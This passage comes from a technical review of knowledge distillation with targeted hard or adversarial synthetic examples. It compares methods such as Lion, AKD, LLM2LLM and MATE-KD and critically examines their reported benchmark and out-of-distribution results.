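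The easy instructions aren't a neutral control, because the prompt used to generate them asks for rare subjects. A better control would be new instructions generated from randomly chosen old ones with the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues come closest to this in a run with the threshold at 0 instead of 1.0, which counts every instruction as hard unless the student outscored the teacher. That run scored 22.4 on AGIEval and 26.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 26.3 and 32.0 at the usual threshold, which is some evidence that selecting hard instructions helps. Performance also declined at a threshold of 2.0, which they attribute to less variety among the hard instructions.

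### The referee's biases

Language models that compare two answers may favour one because of its position. Lion therefore scores each pair in both orders and averages the results. If the referee adds a point to whichever answer comes first, the gap is a point too large in one order and a point too small in the other, so averaging cancels the bias. Without averaging, a one-point bias would be as large as the threshold.

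Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't remove a referee's bias towards a particular style. In Lion, ChatGPT is both the teacher and the referee. If it gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, the gap between the teacher's and student's scores grows on every instruction, and some instructions that the student answered well will count as hard. The referee is also likely to miss the teacher's mistakes, so a question that only the student answered correctly can count as hard. Only a separate check of the teacher's answers would catch this.

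Graders can also score longer answers higher. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, found this in a reward model, a smaller model trained to score the quality of replies. They used this model to select the questions a student answered worst. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, this worked less well than selecting questions at random.

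The same concern applies to Lion's score of 98.4 on Vicuna-Instructions, since GPT-4 was the grader. Jiang and colleagues regraded the replies with a procedure that corrects for position and other biases. Lion-13B rose from 96.6 to 100.2, while Alpaca-13B fell from 76.9 to 74.7. They also cite Gudibande and colleagues' (2023) warning that such students pick up ChatGPT's style more readily than its ability. Lion-13B fits that description fairly well, since it nearly matched ChatGPT when GPT-4 graded its prose but got only about three-quarters of ChatGPT's score on the reasoning tests.

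### Hard exercises for code

*AKD* (Oulkadda and Perez, 2025) used a similar loop for programming but found weak spots in a different way. The teacher writes Python exercises on a range of topics, setting each in the work of some profession for variety, and solves them. The student then attempts the same exercises. It is trained on each pair of solutions with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer than the other. The teacher's solution is always the preferred one.

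DPO assigns each solution a reward $R$, which is higher the more training has increased the student's probability of writing that solution. The margin for an exercise $p$ is

$$M(p) = R(\text{teacher's solution}) - R(\text{student's solution})$$

A small margin means that the student has not yet learned to prefer the teacher's solution to its own. AKD picks such exercises more often, with probability

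$$P(p) = \frac{\exp(-M(p))}{\sum_{p'}\exp(-M(p'))}$$

where the sum runs over a batch of exercises. If one exercise has a margin 1 lower than another, AKD is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it.

The margin doesn't show whether the student's program works. Oulkadda and Perez assume that the teacher's solution is better without running either program, so the student may learn to avoid its own correct solutions. They suggest that future work use compiler feedback.

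They first asked the teacher for exercises similar to the hardest ones, but it produced too few, and those were too much like the originals. They then wrote three prompts, each for a specific kind of change. In the "incremental" prompt, they asked the teacher to add complexity and edge cases in small steps. In the "opposite" prompt, they asked it to change an assumption in the original exercise, and in the "deceptive" prompt, they asked for exercises that look simple but aren't.

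If the original exercise is to average a list of temperatures, an incremental version might include missing readings that the program has to skip, and an opposite version might mix Celsius and Fahrenheit. A deceptive exercise might ask for the date one month after a given date, which is easy for most dates but not for 31 January. The small steps are meant to keep each exercise just beyond the student's current ability. Oulkadda and Perez write this as $D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{hard}} + \Delta D$, but they don't measure difficulty, so the size of the step depends on how the teacher interprets the prompt.

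They tested five pairs of teacher and student on two benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 Python functions to complete, and MBPP has short programming tasks described in plain English. The "plus" versions keep the same problems but check each program with many more tests. The changes in the students' scores, in percentage points, were:

| Teacher | Student | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
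| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | +3.6 | 0.0 | +8.7 | +6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-1.5 | +3.1 | +1.0 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Phi-1.5 | +2.3 | +1.7 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | +1.8 | +3.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | −2.5 | −1.2 | +1.9 | +1.9 |

These students have 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 0.7 to 6.4 million tokens. Most of the changes are small. A 3.6-point gain on HumanEval is six more problems solved, and a single score near 36% has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The largest gain, on MBPP, came with the weakest teacher, which scored only 43.1% there. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 76.9% on MBPP but didn't improve the same student there, although the student's training set was also much smaller in that case.

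The controls provide little evidence that the adversarial steps help. On HumanEval, AKD scored 38% with 1,600 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions to the same exercises also scored 38%, as did fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from APPS, an existing collection of programming problems. The generated exercises therefore matched APPS with fewer examples, but training on preferences scored no higher than simply imitating the teacher's solutions.

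DPO without the adversarial steps scored 35%. The text gives AKD's advantage as 4 points, but the table shows 3, which is about five problems. The baseline used the whole synthetic dataset at once, so the comparison mainly tests whether ordering exercises by difficulty helps. It is also uncertain which student was used, because the comparison lists Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as its teacher, but that pair scored 34.7% in the main results.

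### Generating from wrong answers

A referee isn't necessary if the training data already has correct answers. *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) counts an example as hard if the student gets it wrong after training on it. For each hard example, the teacher (GPT-3.5) receives the question and its correct answer and writes one new example that tests the same idea. The new examples are added to the training data, and a fresh copy of the student (Llama-2-7B) is trained on the full set. The process runs for ten rounds.

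The method is for tasks with very little data. Lee and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, starting from 20 to 100 real examples, which they call seeds:

| Training data | School maths (GSM8K) | Legal cases (CaseHOLD) | Voice commands (SNIPS) | Question types (TREC) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 1.6 | 28.8 | 60.1 | 26.2 | 52.9 |
| Random word edits | 15.2 | 62.2 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 63.2 |
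| Every seed rephrased by ChatGPT | 18.1 | 63.4 | 89.9 | 32.8 | 88.1 |
| More real examples | 19.9 | 37.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 72.9 |
| LLM2LLM | 23.7 | 64.5 | 92.1 | 78.8 | 92.7 |

LLM2LLM beat the other kinds of synthetic data on all five tasks, by 0.7 to 6.4 points. It used 471 new examples on GSM8K and 38 to 198 on the other tasks, and the alternatives used about as many or more. Real examples did better than LLM2LLM only on TREC.

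Some of these scores change sharply with a small number of extra examples. On TREC, the student scored 26.2% after training on 60 real examples and 80.8% after training on 90. At this scale, any extra data may be enough to teach the student what the task is, whether or not the examples are hard. The advantage also shrinks when there is more real data. With all 7,473 GSM8K training problems, LLM2LLM raised accuracy from 36.0% to 41.2%, using 14,925 new examples. With all 45,000 CaseHOLD examples, it added 0.2 points.

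An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of targeting than the rephrasing baseline does, because the baseline alters existing examples, while LLM2LLM generates new ones. On GSM8K, Lee and colleagues generated all the new examples in a single round, five for each seed the student got wrong. This produced 490 examples, so the student must have failed on 98 of the 100 seeds, and the round was hardly targeted. The student trained on these examples scored 16.3%, compared with 23.7% after ten rounds. The gap could plausibly come from repeated targeting, or from ten separate requests producing more varied examples than one request for five.

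Two other design choices lowered accuracy on GSM8K. When the teacher also wrote variations on its own earlier examples, the number of new examples rose to 4,302, but accuracy fell to 18.3%. Lee and colleagues had noticed logical errors in some generated examples, and variations on those examples can repeat the errors. Accuracy was also lower, at 14.7%, when the same student continued training from round to round, although that run generated only 230 new examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student overfitted to the small set of seed examples. Lion also keeps training the same student, but it started with far more data.

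A better teacher usually helped. Starting from 74 GSM8K problems, the student scored 11.8% with Llama-2-70B as the teacher, 19.6% with GPT-3.5, and 19.8% with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Choosing what to generate from

Kessler and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the earlier studies lack. They kept the teacher and the generation procedure the same and changed only how they chose the examples that the teacher imitates. In the control, they chose these examples at random, which is equivalent to generating one large dataset without looking at the student. They used four reasoning tasks, each with a different student of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and averaged three runs. GPT-4o was the teacher on three tasks and o3-mini on Game of 24. Each round, they added 1,000 new examples and trained a fresh copy of the student on all those generated so far.

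The most effective measure of difficulty was also one of the cheapest. It is the student's uncertainty about its own answer $\hat y$ to question $x$:

$$\text{uncertainty} = -\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_j \ln p^{\text{student}}(\hat y_j \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

The score is the negative natural log of the probability the student gave each token of its own answer, averaged over the tokens. If the student gave every token a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.11, and if it gave every token 0.6, the score is 0.51. The calculation doesn't require the teacher, a referee or the correct answer. Kessler and colleagues had the correct answers, but measuring the student's loss on them worked less well.

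Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best method on each task. Selecting by uncertainty worked best overall, though selecting with the reward model was slightly better on ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction. Choosing only the questions on which a referee scored the student well below the teacher helped somewhat. Lion's method, which takes half its examples from the easy group, did little better than random selection.

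This ranking rests on narrow margins. One method counts as beating another if their averages differ by more than the sum of their standard errors, which is a lenient standard with three runs. Lion includes easy examples to maintain variety across many kinds of instruction, but each student here learned a single task, so the result for Lion may not extend to its original setting. Still, Lion's selection took far more of the teacher's time, and Kessler and colleagues conclude that this time would be better used to generate more data.

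They also checked whether difficult examples lead to difficult new ones. The difficulty of a single example barely predicts the difficulty of the new one generated from it, because the teacher may simplify the problem as it rewrites it. Across whole datasets, though, the typical difficulty of the new examples rises and falls with that of the originals. This kind of generator can therefore make a dataset harder on average, but it can't reliably find another question that exposes a particular weakness.

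Much of the benefit of synthetic data is unrelated to difficulty. Before any targeting, Kessler and colleagues raised accuracy considerably by replacing the answers in the original datasets with the teacher's worked solutions. They attribute the gain to the reasoning steps and the more consistent format.

Untargeted prompts can be less useful. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) used a version of Llama-3.1-70B to write new prompts from randomly drawn examples. Adding these prompts helped the student only to a limited extent, because noisy examples diluted the good ones. The paper proposes training on the synthetic data first and finishing with the original data.

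*Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) takes targeting further by testing the student on separate areas of knowledge, ranking the gaps, and generating data for the most serious ones. The student moves to the next stage only after mastering the current one. The teachers are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the students have 3 to 14 billion parameters. Targeting a whole area of weakness, instead of relying on variations of one failed question, could help with the mismatch that Kessler and colleagues found.

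### Evidence on unfamiliar inputs

Higher average scores on these benchmarks are not necessarily evidence of robustness, because Lee and colleagues, like Kessler and colleagues, drew the original examples and the test questions from the same datasets. Their results show that a student can learn a task from less data, but they don't show that it performs well when the data changes. Lee and colleagues did check that the generated examples differ from the test questions, but that only rules out leaked answers.

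*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) defines a targeted generator as one whose data improves the student's average performance on validation datasets. A generator could meet that definition even if its data made the student worse on unusual inputs.

Lion comes closest to an out-of-distribution test. Its students were trained on general instructions and then tested, without worked examples, on exam questions and puzzles from other sources. In the ablation, replacing easy instructions with hard ones raised the AGIEval score from 22.1 to 24.3 and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 24.3 to 30.8. But chance is 22.5 on the first test and 29.7 on the second, so the students trained only on hard instructions did barely better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues also don't measure how much the hard instructions, many of them about maths and coding, resemble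 the test questions.

AKD provides a small test of a change in exercise format. Most of its exercises follow the HumanEval format, in which the student completes a function, and only a few use plain descriptions like those in MBPP. With either teacher, Phi-1.5 improved on HumanEval but got worse on MBPP. These changes are within the margin of error, but they are consistent with the student having mostly learned the format of the exercises. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ don't test this kind of shift, because they check answers to the same problems more strictly.

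A more direct test for mathematics would change the names and numbers in GSM8K's test problems, reword them, or add an irrelevant detail. If targeted data improves robustness, a student trained on it should lose less accuracy on the altered problems than one trained on the same amount of randomly seeded data. Kessler and colleagues already have both kinds of student, so they would need only the altered problems.

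One reason to run such tests is that Deniz and colleagues found that the OOD score of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 collapsed, and they blame this on training with the teacher's text alone. Lion and LLM2LLM use the student's answers to decide what to generate, but train the student only on text that the teacher wrote or that came with the dataset. AKD also trains the student on its own programs, as examples of what to avoid, but doesn't check whether they are wrong.

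## Labelling hard examples and mixing them into training

A hard example needs a label before the student can train on it. This can be the original example's label, the label specified in the generator's prompt, or the teacher's soft label for the new text.

### Three possible labels

The original label can be reused only if the rewrite doesn't change the answer, so it is wrong for MATE-KD's "surprisingly terrible remake". Other rewrites have no clear label. One review called a film good news for anyone under the spell of a director's "previous films", which the generator changed to "previous mistakes". The new phrase could be an insult or an affectionate joke, and Rashid and colleagues class the rewrite as ambiguous. Unlike a plain "positive" or "negative", a soft label such as (0.6, 0.4) can express this doubt.

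A prompt can also ask for a particular label. Stacey and Rei gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a pair and asked for one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. GPT-3 often failed to deliver the requested relation, but asking for all three kept the classes roughly balanced. They then trained TinyBERT students on SNLI and the same 47,955 generated pairs, using either GPT-3's labels or soft labels from a BERT teacher:

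| Training | SNLI test | MNLI-mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.3 | 55.5 |
| Labels only, plus generated pairs with the generator's labels | 78.2 | 46.5 |
| Plain distillation | 80.3 | 57.7 |
| Distillation, plus generated pairs with the teacher's soft labels | 80.5 | 59.9 |

Training on the generated pairs lowered the student's MNLI-mismatched score by 9.0 points with one kind of label and raised it by 2.2 with the other. The SNLI test score hardly changed in either case, so anyone checking only that score would have missed the drop. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, all based on photo captions, and these probably outweighed the bad labels on captions. For other kinds of text, the student had little besides the generated pairs to learn from.

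The two runs differ in more than the labels, because one of them also used distillation on the original data. A run with the teacher's single most likely answer as the label would show whether the soft label helps because it is more often right or because it includes the teacher's probabilities for the other answers. The generator was a small version of GPT-3, and a current model would probably produce the requested relation much more often. The nine-point loss is a reason to check a generator's labels, but it is not evidence that they are always this bad.

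### Teacher errors on hard inputs

A teacher can help a student without labelling every example correctly. Stacey and Rei's BERT teacher scored only 75.0% on MNLI-mismatched, so it probably mislabelled a substantial share of the generated pairs, but its soft labels still helped. A stronger teacher, DeBERTa, scored 84.8% but raised TinyBERT only from 59.9% to 60.1%. BERT, a larger student, gained more from the stronger teacher, scoring 77.1% instead of 75.8%.

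But those pairs came from a prompt that didn't depend on the student. Searching for inputs where the student and teacher disagree also finds the teacher's mistakes. Suppose that on a two-answer task the teacher is right on 90% of altered inputs and the student on 80%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 26% of inputs: 18% where only the teacher is right and 8% where only the student is. The teacher is therefore wrong on 31% of the inputs where they disagree, three times its usual error rate. That share is lower if the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. Rashid and colleagues don't report how often their teacher was right on the altered text, so the real rate for MATE-KD is unknown.

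Experiments with planted errors confirm that students copy them. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a teacher was trained to write "tha" instead of "the", and its student made the same error. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a language-model teacher that put a made-up item ID at a fixed place in its lists in 18.5% of samples. After distillation with the usual KL divergence, the student put a made-up ID there in 12.3% of samples, although mostly not the same ID as the teacher's.

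None of the students made this error after training with the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the teacher and student in the formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{student}} \ln \frac{p_i^{\text{student}}}{p_i^{\text{teacher}}}$$

Each answer is now weighted by the student's probability for it, so a string the student would almost never write has almost no effect. This protection is probably much weaker in a three-way classifier, because the student usually gives every label some probability.

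Students don't copy every error, however. *EchoDistill* (2026) reports on distillation for audio language models, where the teacher receives a clean recording and the student a noisy one. When the teacher was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer 34% of the time and the correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 43.3% correct after standard reinforcement learning. When the teacher was right, distillation beat reinforcement learning by about three points. On these figures, distillation gives higher overall accuracy as long as the teacher is right on at least a moderate share of the inputs.

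Using a larger teacher does not reliably fix the problem. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compares the probabilities that language-model teachers assign to correct and incorrect worked solutions of the same problem. On some tasks, the teacher assigned a higher probability to the incorrect solution more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this rate by only a few percentage points, and some larger teachers did worse.

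### When a correct teacher still does harm

A teacher can be right about a hard example and still make the student less robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this in image classification. Some images can be classified robustly only with features that the student is too small to represent. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match that confidence only by memorising random detail.

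The gradient shows why. In their two-answer model, let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct answer and $p$ the student's. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct answer is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - q$$

A student that can't represent the useful feature starts near $p=0.5$. If the teacher is also unsure, with $q=0.5$, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If $q=0.99$, the gradient is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student's score up. The student can raise it only by fitting the noise in that particular image. An attacker can then add similar noise to a new image and outweigh the useful features the student learned. Lee and Chung prove that in this model the error rate under attack stays at about one half or more, even though the student has learned the useful features it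 can represent.

To find such images in CIFAR-10, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods and ten seeds, and took each network at its best epoch, before overfitting set in. They then listed the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. MobileNet-V2, a small network, had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, while a much larger network had 1,559, so the problem depends on the student as well as on the images.

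Shuffling the labels provides a neat test of the memorisation claim. A ResNet-18 trained on these images with random labels still fitted nearly all of them, and its test accuracy under attack followed the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious harm. (This test used ordinary adversarial training, without a teacher.)

Lee and Chung also compared a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images with one that was uncertain. Averaged over five distillation methods, the confident teacher's students scored 40.7% under a strong attack and the uncertain teacher's scored 50.6%, even though the confident teacher was more robust (66.1% against less than 58%). Across 19 teachers, the correlation between uncertainty on the unlearnable images and the student's robustness was above 0.9. The teachers differ in other ways too, so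 softening a single teacher's labels on those images alone would better test whether the uncertainty makes students more robust.

These results concern small attacks on images, and the proof covers a two-layer network. Text students start from pre-trained models and usually train for far fewer than the 200 epochs used here. MATE-KD's generator also keeps producing new sentences, so the student has less chance to memorise any one of them. The risk seems greater when a student trains for many epochs on a fixed pool of rewrites, and greater for attack robustness than for OOD accuracy.

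The closest results in text fit the mechanism but don't test it. TinyBERT gained almost nothing from the stronger DeBERTa teacher, as described above. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that language models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from larger teachers or long worked solutions. Mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from large and small teachers, worked better. Both results suggest that a student can be too small to learn well from a strong teacher, but neither shows that it memorises noise.

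### Hard examples made from a robust teacher

A strong teacher can also work well. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as the teacher, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. They searched for changes to each training image that raised CLIP's error, so the examples were selected for being hard for the teacher rather than for the student. A second network then rebuilt each image from a fixed set of visual patterns, which turned faint noise into more visible changes.

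They kept an altered image only if CLIP still classified it correctly, and the student learned CLIP's soft label for it. They didn't use the original label on altered images because it might be wrong. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three tests of natural shift, consisting of artistic renderings, sketches, and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified:

| Training | Average accuracy |
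|---|---|
| Labels only | 29.2 |
| Distillation on the original images | 34.1 |
| Altered images with ordinary labels | 37.7 |
| Distillation on original and altered images | 47.7 |

Distillation adds about ten points when the altered images are already in the training data, twice as much as without them. This agrees with Stacey and Rei's finding that the usefulness of extra data depends largely on the source of its labels. The student also inherited CLIP's weaknesses. On images with added blur, noise or snow, where CLIP does poorly, the student's error score was 53.2, hardly better than the 54.5 without the method. A rival method that attacked the student instead of CLIP lowered the score to 44.7.

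The gains probably transfer to text only when the teacher has learned much more than the student could learn from its training data. CLIP was trained on huge numbers of sketches and renderings, while the student's training set was mostly photographs. A RoBERTa teacher fine-tuned on QQP has no such advantage on PAWS, where it fails for the same reason as its student.

### Filters and other remedies

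Several remedies reduce the number of teacher errors that reach the student, but most also remove some of the difficulty:

| Remedy | What it discards | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only examples the teacher answers correctly | The hardest questions, and any without a known answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Average several teachers | No examples, but a lone correct teacher loses its influence | Errors the teachers share |
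| Run tests on generated code | Programs that fail, and tasks without tests | Bugs the tests don't cover |
| Vote over several sampled answers | Questions on which the votes split | Mistakes the teacher makes consistently |
| Limit how much the text or image can change | Larger shifts, some of them realistic | Errors close to the original input |

The strictest filter keeps only correct answers. *Imprinting* (2026) applies a version of it to several teachers, keeping a science or maths question only if every teacher produces at least one correct response. When the answer has no fixed form, a separate language model compares the response with a reference answer. The filter gives each teacher's student the same questions, but it also removes a question for every student if any one teacher fails to answer it correctly.

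Filtering a teacher's responses too strictly can make the student worse. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that students trained on all of a teacher's responses did better than students trained only on the correct ones. A wrong final answer may follow several useful steps, and removing such answers leaves fewer responses to the difficult questions. These responses were worked solutions written by language models, so the result may not hold for a three-way classifier, whose wrong labels come with no useful steps.

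Stacey and Rei use a more lenient filter on labelled data. They keep the teacher's soft label if its most likely answer is correct, or if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the student does. For example, if the correct answer is "neutral" and the teacher gives it 0.4 but gives "entailment" 0.5, the teacher is wrong, but its label can still help a student that gives "neutral" only 0.1. Neither this filter nor the stricter one works on a generated input whose correct answer is unknown.

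Averaging several teachers' predictions doesn't require knowing the correct label. Stacey and Rei averaged the probabilities of seven BERT teachers for each input and trained a student of the same size to match them. On MNLI-mismatched, this raised the student's accuracy from 75.4% to 75.9% with plain distillation, and from 75.8% to 76.4% when generated pairs were added. The gains are small but consistent, since DeBERTa showed a similar pattern. The method requires running seven teachers on every example. All seven had trained on SNLI, so averaging can't correct a shortcut they all learned there.

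Averaging also makes the labels less noisy. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that the variance between separately trained students grows in proportion to the noise in the teacher's output. Averaging four independent outputs divides the variance of that noise by four, so students should differ less from run to run, but it doesn't correct errors the teacher makes consistently.

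Voting uses the same idea with a single language model. If seven of eight sampled answers to a maths problem agree, the student can train on one of the seven. If the votes split four to four, the problem is discarded. This works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but not for essays, because no two will match. Code can be checked much more directly by running it. Compiler feedback only shows that a program is valid code, so tests have to check its output too.

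Limiting how much an example can be changed avoids some of the difficult cases. For ResNet-18, Lee and Chung found 5,217 unlearnable images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, 642 at a limit of 4, and 38 at a limit of 2. The gap in student robustness between the best and worst teachers fell from 13.6 points at the limit of 8 to 2.0 at the limit of 2. MATE-KD's masking rate also limits the change, but much more crudely.

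### How much generated data to use

MATE-KD weights its three losses equally, so two thirds of the training signal comes from the teacher, and half of that comes from altered text. Equal weights need no tuning, but Rashid and colleagues don't compare them with other weightings, so there is no evidence that they are best.

They also use one altered copy of each original. One copy made with TinyBERT's word replacement improved plain distillation by 0.35 points, while about 20 copies gave poor results. With 20 copies, the original text makes up less than 5% of the student's training data, so clumsy or misleading replacements have much more influence.

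The evidence against large amounts of data is limited. Rashid and colleagues don't give the scores for the larger set, and TinyBERT reports that augmentation contributed strongly to its results. The RoBERTa students may have needed different training settings. One-to-one is a sensible starting ratio, but it hasn't been shown to be the best one.

Repeating hard examples also changes the training mixture. Stacey and Rei took the SNLI examples that the student had misclassified and repeated each one six times. With a BERT teacher, TinyBERT gained 5.9 points on SNLI-hard over plain distillation but lost 1.8 on MNLI-mismatched. With a DeBERTa teacher, it gained 5.5 and lost 3.2. The larger loss is consistent with a stronger teacher pushing a small student too far towards hard examples, but the DeBERTa runs also had no early stopping.

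### When to use it

Studies differ on whether to train on the correct labels first or last. ComKD ends with the correct labels, and the study of Llama post-training described earlier recommends finishing on the original data. Stacey and Rei instead train on the correct labels for two epochs, then distil for up to ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate. They say this order worked best for them.

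Ending training on the original dataset's correct labels can repair mistakes that the student copied from its teacher. But that dataset also contains misleading patterns, so a long final phase on MNLI could teach the student again that shared words mean entailment. A short phase with a low learning rate seems safer, and comparing HANS scores before and after it would show whether the shortcut had returned.

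Difficulty can also rise gradually, as in ComKD and AKD. MATE-KD could start by masking 10% of the words and work up to 30%, instead of masking 30% throughout. Lee and Chung's mechanism gives some reason to delay confident labels on hard inputs, but a delay can't help with inputs the student will never be able to represent. Softening the labels on those inputs or removing them makes more sense.

### Signs of a bad mixture

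A student's score on the original task can stay stable while its performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data gets worse, as happened with the generator's labels in Stacey and Rei's experiment. Researchers can detect this damage with a few hundred labelled examples from another source, provided they keep those examples separate from the final OOD test.

A small drop on the original task isn't always a bad sign either. Stacey and Rei turned off early stopping in their HANS experiments because they expected MNLI accuracy to fall as HANS accuracy rose. Stopping at the best MNLI score could have discarded the more robust student.

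It is more worrying if the student keeps improving on the generated examples while doing worse on new ones. In Lee and Chung's comparison, students ended training 7.2 points below their best test accuracy under attack with the confident teacher, but only 0.5 points below it with the uncertain one. Researchers can check for the same pattern in a text experiment by setting aside some generated examples and plotting the student's accuracy on them after each epoch.

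If the student still does badly, the next step is to find out whether the teacher or the student is the cause. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) recommends tracking each model's error against the truth and the distance between the two models. If the student matches the teacher closely but still gets the task wrong, more distillation won't help, and the teacher or its labels need to change. If the student can't match the teacher, it may be too small or the examples too hard.

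Measuring the teacher's error requires correct answers, which people can supply for a sample. The sample should come from the examples with the highest disagreement, because the teacher's accuracy on ordinary validation data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. Two hundred examples are enough for a rough estimate. If the teacher is right on 70% of them, the standard error is about 3 points.

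## Results on out-of-distribution tests and word-substitution attacks

Three generator-based methods, MATE-KD, CILDA and ComKD, have published OOD scores for the same pair of models, with RoBERTa-large as teacher and DistilRoBERTa as student. The ComKD scores below come from Li and colleagues, who didn't test on IMDB, and the rest from Haidar and colleagues:

| Training | HANS | PAWS | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
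| Labels only | 58.6 | 34.7 | 83.7 |
| Plain distillation | 58.9 | 36.5 | 84.0 |
| Annealing-KD | 61.2 | 35.8 | 84.6 |
| MATE-KD | 66.6 | 38.3 | 85.0 |
| CILDA | 68.1 | 40.5 | 85.2 |
| ComKD | 68.6 | 35.2 | – |
| Teacher | 78.2 | 43.3 | 88.9 |

Annealing-KD uses the gradually rising teacher logits that ComKD adopted. It adds no new text, so it is a useful comparison for the methods that do.

On HANS, plain distillation scores 19.3 points below the teacher. MATE-KD closes about 40% of that gap and CILDA about 48%. On PAWS, they close 26% and 59% of the corresponding gap, and on IMDB, 20% and 24%. ComKD closes about half the gap on HANS but gains almost nothing on PAWS, where it scores 0.4 points above the fine-tuned student in its own paper (34.8) and 1.3 points below plain distillation in the table above.

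The HANS column is the best published evidence that an adversarial generator makes a student more robust. It is weaker than it looks.

### Two scores for the same method

Li and colleagues report a HANS score of 63.6 for MATE-KD, three points lower than Rashid and colleagues reported in the original paper. With this score, MATE-KD closes about 26% of the gap between Li and colleagues' fine-tuned student, which scored 58.6, and the teacher. Their MNLI score for MATE-KD is slightly higher than the original, 86.3 compared with 85.8, so they probably trained a new student.

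A difference of this size is normal. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and found a gap of about four points between the best and worst HANS scores. For RoBERTa-large, the spread on HANS was ten times that on MNLI after adjusting for test set size. They attribute this instability to the similarity of the test examples. HANS pairs come from templates, so a model that changes its answer to one pair tends to change it for many others. The 30,000 pairs therefore measure a student much less precisely than 30,000 unrelated pairs would.

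Zhou and colleagues also found that, as training proceeds, accuracy on the ordinary validation data is a poor guide to accuracy on tests like HANS. Rashid and colleagues chose their checkpoint by its GLUE development score and then tested it on HANS. Another checkpoint with nearly the same MNLI accuracy might have scored several points higher or lower on HANS.

None of the three papers reports how its OOD scores vary between runs. A four-point range over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, a little below the two to three points estimated earlier from the 100 BERT models. With one run per method, the difference between two methods then has a standard error of between 1.8 and 4.2 points. CILDA's 1.5-point lead over MATE-KD and ComKD's half-point lead over CILDA are both smaller than one standard error. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain over plain distillation,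 because all four students trained with a generator (counting MATE-KD twice) scored between 63.6 and 68.6, while both baselines scored below 59.

The teacher's score also appears to come from a single run, and the shares depend on it. If another RoBERTa-large had scored 75.2 on HANS, MATE-KD's share would rise from 40% to 47% with no change in the student. If it had scored 81.2, the share would fall to 35%.

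### The missing baseline and the shared authors

The plain distillation row may actually show a student trained only on labels. Rashid and colleagues compare MATE-KD with a model called "DistilRoBERTa", which scored 58.9 on HANS and 36.5 on PAWS. In their GLUE results, that name refers to the student trained only on labels. Haidar and colleagues later list the same two scores as plain distillation and give slightly lower ones for the labels-only student. Either Rashid and colleagues named a distilled student after its architecture, or Haidar and colleagues put a labels-only student in the wrong row.

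If the 58.9 belongs to a fine-tuned student, none of the three papers contains a HANS score for plain distillation, and MATE-KD's gain would measure the combined effect of the teacher and the generator. Some of that gain could come from distillation itself. In experiments by Du and colleagues, plain distillation raised MiniLM's HANS score by 2.3 points, although that could have been chance.

The three papers aren't independent. Mehdi Rezagholizadeh is an author of all of them and Ahmad Rashid of two, and the work comes largely from one laboratory, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. The later papers also seem to reuse earlier results. Li and colleagues and Haidar and colleagues report identical HANS and PAWS scores for the teacher and for Annealing-KD, and the MATE-KD scores on those tests in Haidar and colleagues exactly match those in the original paper. Agreement between the tables therefore doesn't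 confirm the results. The CILDA paper's text names SciTail as the OOD test for the student trained on QQP, but its table lists PAWS. The table is probably right, since SciTail is an inference task and the numbers match PAWS scores published elsewhere.

### Paraphrases and film reviews

The PAWS gains are small in absolute terms. MATE-KD's 1.8-point gain over plain distillation amounts to 12 of the 677 pairs, and CILDA's 4.0-point gain amounts to 27. Every model in the table, including the teacher, still scores below chance.

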